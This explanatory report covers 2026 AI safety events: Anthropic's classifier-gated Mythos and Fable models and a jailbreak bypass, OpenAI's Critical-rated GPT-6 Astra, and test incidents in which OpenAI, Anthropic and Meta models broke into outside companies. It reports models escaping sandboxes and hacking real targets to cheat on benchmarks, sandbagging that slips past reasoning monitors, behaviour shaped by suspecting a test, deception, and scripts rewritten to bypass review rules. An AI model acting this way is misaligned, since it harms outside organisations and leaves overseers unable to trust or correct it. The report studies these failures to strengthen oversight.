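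### One model with two levels of access

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with additional classifiers. When these detect a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, chief executive Dario Amodei later put the wait at four months. That is roughly right if counted from late February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

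Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On biology, the company again judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Public release therefore depended on the classifiers. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

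Anthropic's own red team tried to break the safeguards first, followed by outsiders in a bug bounty, according to SecurityWeek. The UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers also tried. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, but CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not say whether anyone had found partial ones. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

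A partial bypass led to the model's suspension within days. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

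Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By that account, the bypass had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

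Like a HarmBench score, a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't show how dangerous they are. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and some jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests within that margin. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would have rated low on added ability, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that rates it low.

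In June, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the skills of attack and defence are too similar for a classifier to separate cleanly. Finding a flaw in order to fix it looks much like finding it in order to use it, so a developer either leaves some way round the classifiers or removes much of the model's ability to write code. The extra false alarms after the June repair support this argument. To deal with this problem, Anthropic bases its decisions partly on who is asking.

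The November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable, the public version, sends most flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and most flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one verification programme, and life scientists can apply for lighter safeguards through another. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

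Anthropic's published scores show that much now depends on the safeguards. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than the previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%. An ordinary model can overtake a restricted one within a generation, so restricting only the top model would not keep these abilities from the public for long.

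### The delays announced in November

On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the safeguards had fallen behind. The essay also proposed principles for AI laws. Press reports described the delay in different ways because Anthropic had held back several things at once.

The six-week delay most likely applied to training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first main stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also described a training delay. But Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported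 that the public release was delayed by six weeks.

The passages that Johnson quotes discuss the release separately and don't give its date. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had restricted access in April because of a test of what the model could do, but this time the reason was a test of the protections. Amodei's explanation doesn't state the standard or how far short the classifiers fell, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was or check whether Anthropic has fixed it when releases resume.

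Amodei called the delays costly and described six weeks as "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors seem to have been untroubled (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei said that Anthropic might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. As at OpenAI, the company's own leaders will judge whether that progress is sufficient.

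Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had taken a smaller step in February, when it reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely. Early versions still caused problems, according to the April card. One was told to try to escape from a secured test computer, succeeded, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another put an employee's internal code on a public page against the employee's wishes. Keeping a model from customers does not prevent such accidents, because they can happen as soon as the developer's own staff start using it.

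## GPT-6 Astra: a model released with a Critical rating and a successor cancelled

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated Critical, and it went on general release on September 3, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it had behaved in tests.

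### What a Critical rating required

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reasoned that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

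If a model reached the Critical threshold, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, so it would have to write it when it already had a dangerous model.

The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, but company leaders can reject its advice on any particular model.

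### How OpenAI reached the rating

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also told the US government, a disclosure that a White House official described as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

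Work that met the new controls continued, so this was less than the complete halt that the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI could reply that the framework required a halt only until the controls were specified, and that it had specified them. The rule did restrict OpenAI, since a significant number of workloads were still on hold on August 18. But OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding which of its own projects met it.

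On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating and described some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

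Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that began when the browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview had left out the sandbox. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These examples cover fewer systems than the "many" specified in the threshold, so OpenAI presumably either had more evidence than it published or read the wording broadly. A broad reading was the cautious choice because it brought stricter requirements.

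In December, the UK's AI Security Institute provided outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitated a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. They compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

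The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion, and it is unclear how the models would have done without the extra access. The institute still thought the result supported the Critical rating of both models. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so money would hardly limit who could attempt such an attack, and preventing one would depend heavily on the safeguards that the institute had switched off.

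### Why good behaviour is harder to prove

A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. Astra was following instructions in these tests, which is very different from sandbagging unprompted. Even so, the finding weakens any rating that rests on low scores, such as OpenAI's judgement that Astra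 is below Critical in biology. The framework's remedy is to draw out the hidden ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it.

Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. They give a model a chance to misbehave, and the result is reassuring if it doesn't. But a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

OpenAI ran a set of such tests on Astra with its outer safeguards off. The first three figures for each model are from its highest reasoning setting.

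| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| Access warning | Looking for a way round the warning | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work | Causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Replayed coding work | An action a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

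OpenAI designed the honeypot after its models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. It chose extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby to test whether a model that kept failing would cheat. Astra left the planted target alone every time and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and access warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them.

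For the last test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees and had each model write the next turn with simulated tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a script to bypass a rule against deploying unreviewed code.

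### How system cards measure evaluation awareness

The usual method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often it mentions being tested. In the replayed coding work, OpenAI found such mentions in 9.6% of Astra's transcripts and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own six environments. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. The gap between these results and OpenAI's 9.6% is probably mostly due to differences between the tests. Apollo's scenarios were artificial, whereas OpenAI based its tests on real work, and OpenAI has found that such realistic context makes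 models less likely to suspect a test.

To check whether such remarks changed anything, OpenAI repeated the coding comparison without the cases in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another measure, which OpenAI calls oversight gaming, counts only cases where the model's reasoning about being watched seems to have led to its behaviour.

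Some simple arithmetic shows how much awareness could hide. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share w of cases, the observed rate is

observed rate = (1 − w) × r

In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had identified half of its runs as possible tests and falsified nothing in them, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, about a hundredth of Sol's. For its rate in the remaining runs to match Sol's, it would have to have identified about 99.5% of its runs as possible tests.

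That is far more than Apollo counted, but Apollo could count only the suspicions that Astra wrote down. Apollo had just three days for the tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems when it wrote no reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

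In another experiment, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the honeypot and told it that a monitor would read only its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none before some successful attacks. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. But if a future system card reports less evaluation awareness, the model may just have stopped writing down its suspicions.

Awareness of being tested can also make a bad result ambiguous. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated internet targets outside the exercise. In some runs, it invented identities to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

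Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, but the institute noted that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

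### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires. It released most of Astra's capabilities to the public but withheld the strongest hacking abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refused more requests.

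OpenAI also had to guard against Astra acting harmfully on its own, so it extended its internal monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools. If the monitor flags a possible unauthorised action, it can pause the task and ask the user to review it, or stop the task if the request came through the programming interface. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this would sometimes disrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI estimated in August that the internal version of the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

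OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It released the model mainly because Astra had behaved better in the alignment tests. This argument is reasonable because the improvement appeared in many different tests. But evaluation awareness makes those tests less reliable, and the monitoring that should catch any mistake had also become less reliable. OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, but it did not give the limit.

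### How the rules changed during 2026

In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework, to show how it would meet new laws in California and the European Union. For its own decisions, OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework, which defines catastrophic risk differently where OpenAI thinks that is useful.

The larger changes began in August, after the Hugging Face breach and the first warning about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the framework, mostly from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described a complete rewrite. OpenAI used milder language in its own announcement, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well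 as release.

OpenAI changed its practice, adding the new alignment tests for internal use, before it changed the document. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published at the end of September, argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI described its guidelines as early and was still working on a framework to formalise them.

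The November rules for research, internal use and release added concrete limits. OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It still used the old High and Critical levels to rate GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

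### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

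OpenAI had just released a model rated Critical for a dangerous ability. GPT-6.1 failed instead on its behavior, for which the framework's capability thresholds set no pass mark.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a successor. One publicly known difference from GPT-6 Astra is that GPT-6.2 reached the High threshold in AI self-improvement. A model meets that threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The only specific precaution the framework lists for this level is stronger security. OpenAI also fixed a weakness that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2's refusals on DNA screening, but that weakness concerned misuse, not deception.

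Outsiders can tell little from these facts about whether OpenAI fixed the faults of GPT-6.1. They would need both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and the pass mark. Jain's explanation that GPT-6.1 fell short of company standards includes neither. They would also benefit from knowing how OpenAI made GPT-6.2. If the company trained GPT-6.1 further until it passed the same tests, the model may have learned little more than how to pass them. It would be more reassuring if OpenAI had trained a separate model that passed on the first attempt, or if GPT-6.2 did well on tests that OpenAI wrote afterwards.

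### Two readings of the cancellation

The cancellation can be read as evidence that voluntary rules work, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in a competitive market, apparently without any regulator ordering it to. GPT-6.1's failure is also some evidence that the tests are useful, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Recent models often notice that they are being tested, but GPT-6.1 still failed, so OpenAI's tests can evidently still catch some kinds of bad behaviour.

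The opposing reading is that OpenAI's leaders were free to decide differently about the release. The company wrote the alignment standard that GPT-6.1 failed. As The Decoder noted when the 2025 framework appeared, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not raise the overall risk. Other companies can judge the same dangers differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

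OpenAI's commercial interests may also have made this decision easier than others will be. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 might have been a poor product as well as a risky one. The company would find it harder to hold back a model that served its customers well but made catastrophic attacks by others slightly more likely, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

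The second reading is stronger for anyone who has to rely on these rules. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop a release in September 2026, but outsiders can't tell how often a model has come close to the limit and still been released. OpenAI doesn't seem to think its own restraint is enough either. It supports voluntary industry standards on when development should slow or stop, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it urges governments to enact safety requirements and strengthen testing before release.

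OpenAI could make its use of discretion easier to check by publishing the pass marks for its alignment tests before it tests the next model. If it later lowered a mark or released a model that had missed one, outsiders would at least know. In November it also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, and they may see some of these decisions being made.

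## The 2026 testing breaches: evaluations that harmed outside companies

The honeypot that GPT-6 Astra left alone simulated a kind of breach that had already happened. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers while taking hacking tests. None of the developers had intended this, and most of the models involved were taking the tests as part of routine assessments of how dangerous they were.

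### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had got into its systems, but the company did not know which model was behind the attack. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

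The models had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' maximum capability. The models were not supposed to have internet access. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

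OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to cheat. The models left their test environment to look for the test's answers, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

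The attack was an attempt to cheat, and days of hacking didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

OpenAI had early warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the hacking tests, and within days the models had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's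 current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI deactivated the research model and began moving risky work into more isolated environments. It also began requiring monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol during training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

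### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet on July 23, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published its findings on July 30. By then it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the break-in.

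In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that a later scan of about 481 million records had found nothing else as serious.

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

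| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
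| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth in September |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and conceded that it had itself relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own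 beliefs. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because that model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that its models could behave this badly, so it built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on real systems.

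Less is public about Meta's case. According to CTV News, Meta disclosed on August 5 that a configuration error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a hacking test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes a source as saying that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems. On August 7, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta did not name the company its model had attacked. Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reported that Meta was still investigating and planned to publish a full retrospective.

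The UK's AI Security Institute later reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from test environments (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*).

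Anthropic's January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the company started looking only because OpenAI had published an account of its own incident. This is a strong practical argument for prompt disclosure, since developers can learn what to search for from each other's accidents.

### Why a realistic test is dangerous

To find out how much damage a model could do, testers need to use the capable version, switch off most of its safeguards and put it in a realistic setting, all of which make an accident more likely.

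Thorough elicitation means giving a model plenty of time and hard problems. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from agents that did an extremely large amount of reasoning. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have been unsolvable. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Developers can't simply go back to easier tests, because strong models now get full marks on many of them, as Mythos Preview did on Cybench.

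OpenAI later found that the instructions and software normally used with a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But testing with these safeguards in place would provide little evidence of what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

Good hacking exercises contain realistic companies and websites, so a real company does not look out of place. A model that thinks everything is simulated has a reason to attack whatever it finds. The alignment tests of Astra raised the opposite worry, that a model might behave well because it suspected a test.

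Still, several precautions would have barely affected the tests' accuracy. One was checking that the network was really disconnected. Another was monitoring that only alerts staff, which doesn't lower a model's score, although one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as fake. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. The AI Security Institute's exercise with Astra supports this, since attacks on outside targets nearly stopped after the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly.

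The harder choice is whether to allow internet access at all. Real attackers have it, and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realistic testing against the risk. After these incidents, whoever wants to connect a model to the internet during a test should have to justify it, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to take part.

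### The training pauses and the safety-case guidelines

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to attack and strengthen its own research systems. It required evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved before the largest run could go ahead.

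OpenAI had to pause again from September 20 to October 1 after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, EconoTimes reported. The monitoring worked this time, but two months of repairs had still left a gap.

On September 28, during this second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies do the same. OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea to training, before a model is deployed.

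A company that wants to train a model on hacking exercises would have to show in its safety case how it keeps the training from teaching the model to cheat, how it contains the model, and how it would notice misbehaviour. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause it if it discovers a problem that undermines the case.

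These rules might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, while the research model was still in training, staff saw unauthorised internet access, which would have contradicted any claim that OpenAI had contained its models. But someone would have had to connect that observation to the safety case, and OpenAI failed in July partly because warnings did not reach the right people. A written safety case alone would probably not have helped, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and thought it was sound, so an honest safety case would have stated that the models could not get out.

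The veto is stricter than OpenAI's rule for releases, which lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk. However, everyone who holds the veto works for OpenAI. The company also says it is still working towards full safety cases, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The containment rules OpenAI published on November 18 depend less on anyone's argument being right. OpenAI had already announced in October that it would cut off internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are unbreakable. Under the November rules, monitors track everything that frontier research models do. If the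 system that lets staff halt a model becomes unavailable, the model stops. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether the monitors would catch it misbehaving.

### What the existing standards covered

A check before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model that led it was never going to be released. At Anthropic, the break-ins occurred during tests that the company regularly runs before a release, so a release decision that relied on those tests would have come after them.

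Company safety frameworks had rules about testing, but these mainly concerned measuring models accurately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares elements such as when to test a model and how fully to draw out its abilities, but not how to protect outsiders from the test. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development applied only at the Critical level, and no model had that rating in July.

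OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European law mostly covers released models. In some cases it also covers internal models, when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack arguably fits that description, but the wording leaves OpenAI plenty of room to decide whether it applies. Anthropic has since filled part of the gap by setting requirements that outside testing companies must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

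A bill in the US Congress has a similar gap. On July 23, two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, and to report certain serious events, including a loss of control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the attack that the sponsors cited. The draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so its drafters probably did not have a case like this in mind.

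## The Seoul commitments: what companies promised and what they published

Many companies wrote their safety frameworks because they had promised governments that they would. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven of them, all American, had made similar promises to the White House ten months earlier. Neither set of promises is legally binding, so a company that breaks them risks only embarrassment, and only if somebody checks.

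### What the wording leaves open

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the privacy organisation EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to have their own staff and outsiders red-team each major new model for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing.

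The UK government, which organised the Seoul commitments with South Korea, announced that the 16 signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

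| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those stronger than the "current industry frontier" | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming of each major release | Risk assessment before release, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Publication | A report on each significant release | A safety framework, and openness about how the company applies it |
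| Permitted omissions | Dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish | Details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm outweighs the benefit |
| Deadline for reporting on a model | None | None |

The White House text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of frontier models, but "current industry frontier" could mean the frontier in July 2023 or on the day a model is released. Under the first reading, the promises cover almost every flagship model released since then. Under the second, they cover only models that beat every rival, so a company that always comes second would never have to publish anything. The Seoul definition partly closes this gap by including models that match the best.

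Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

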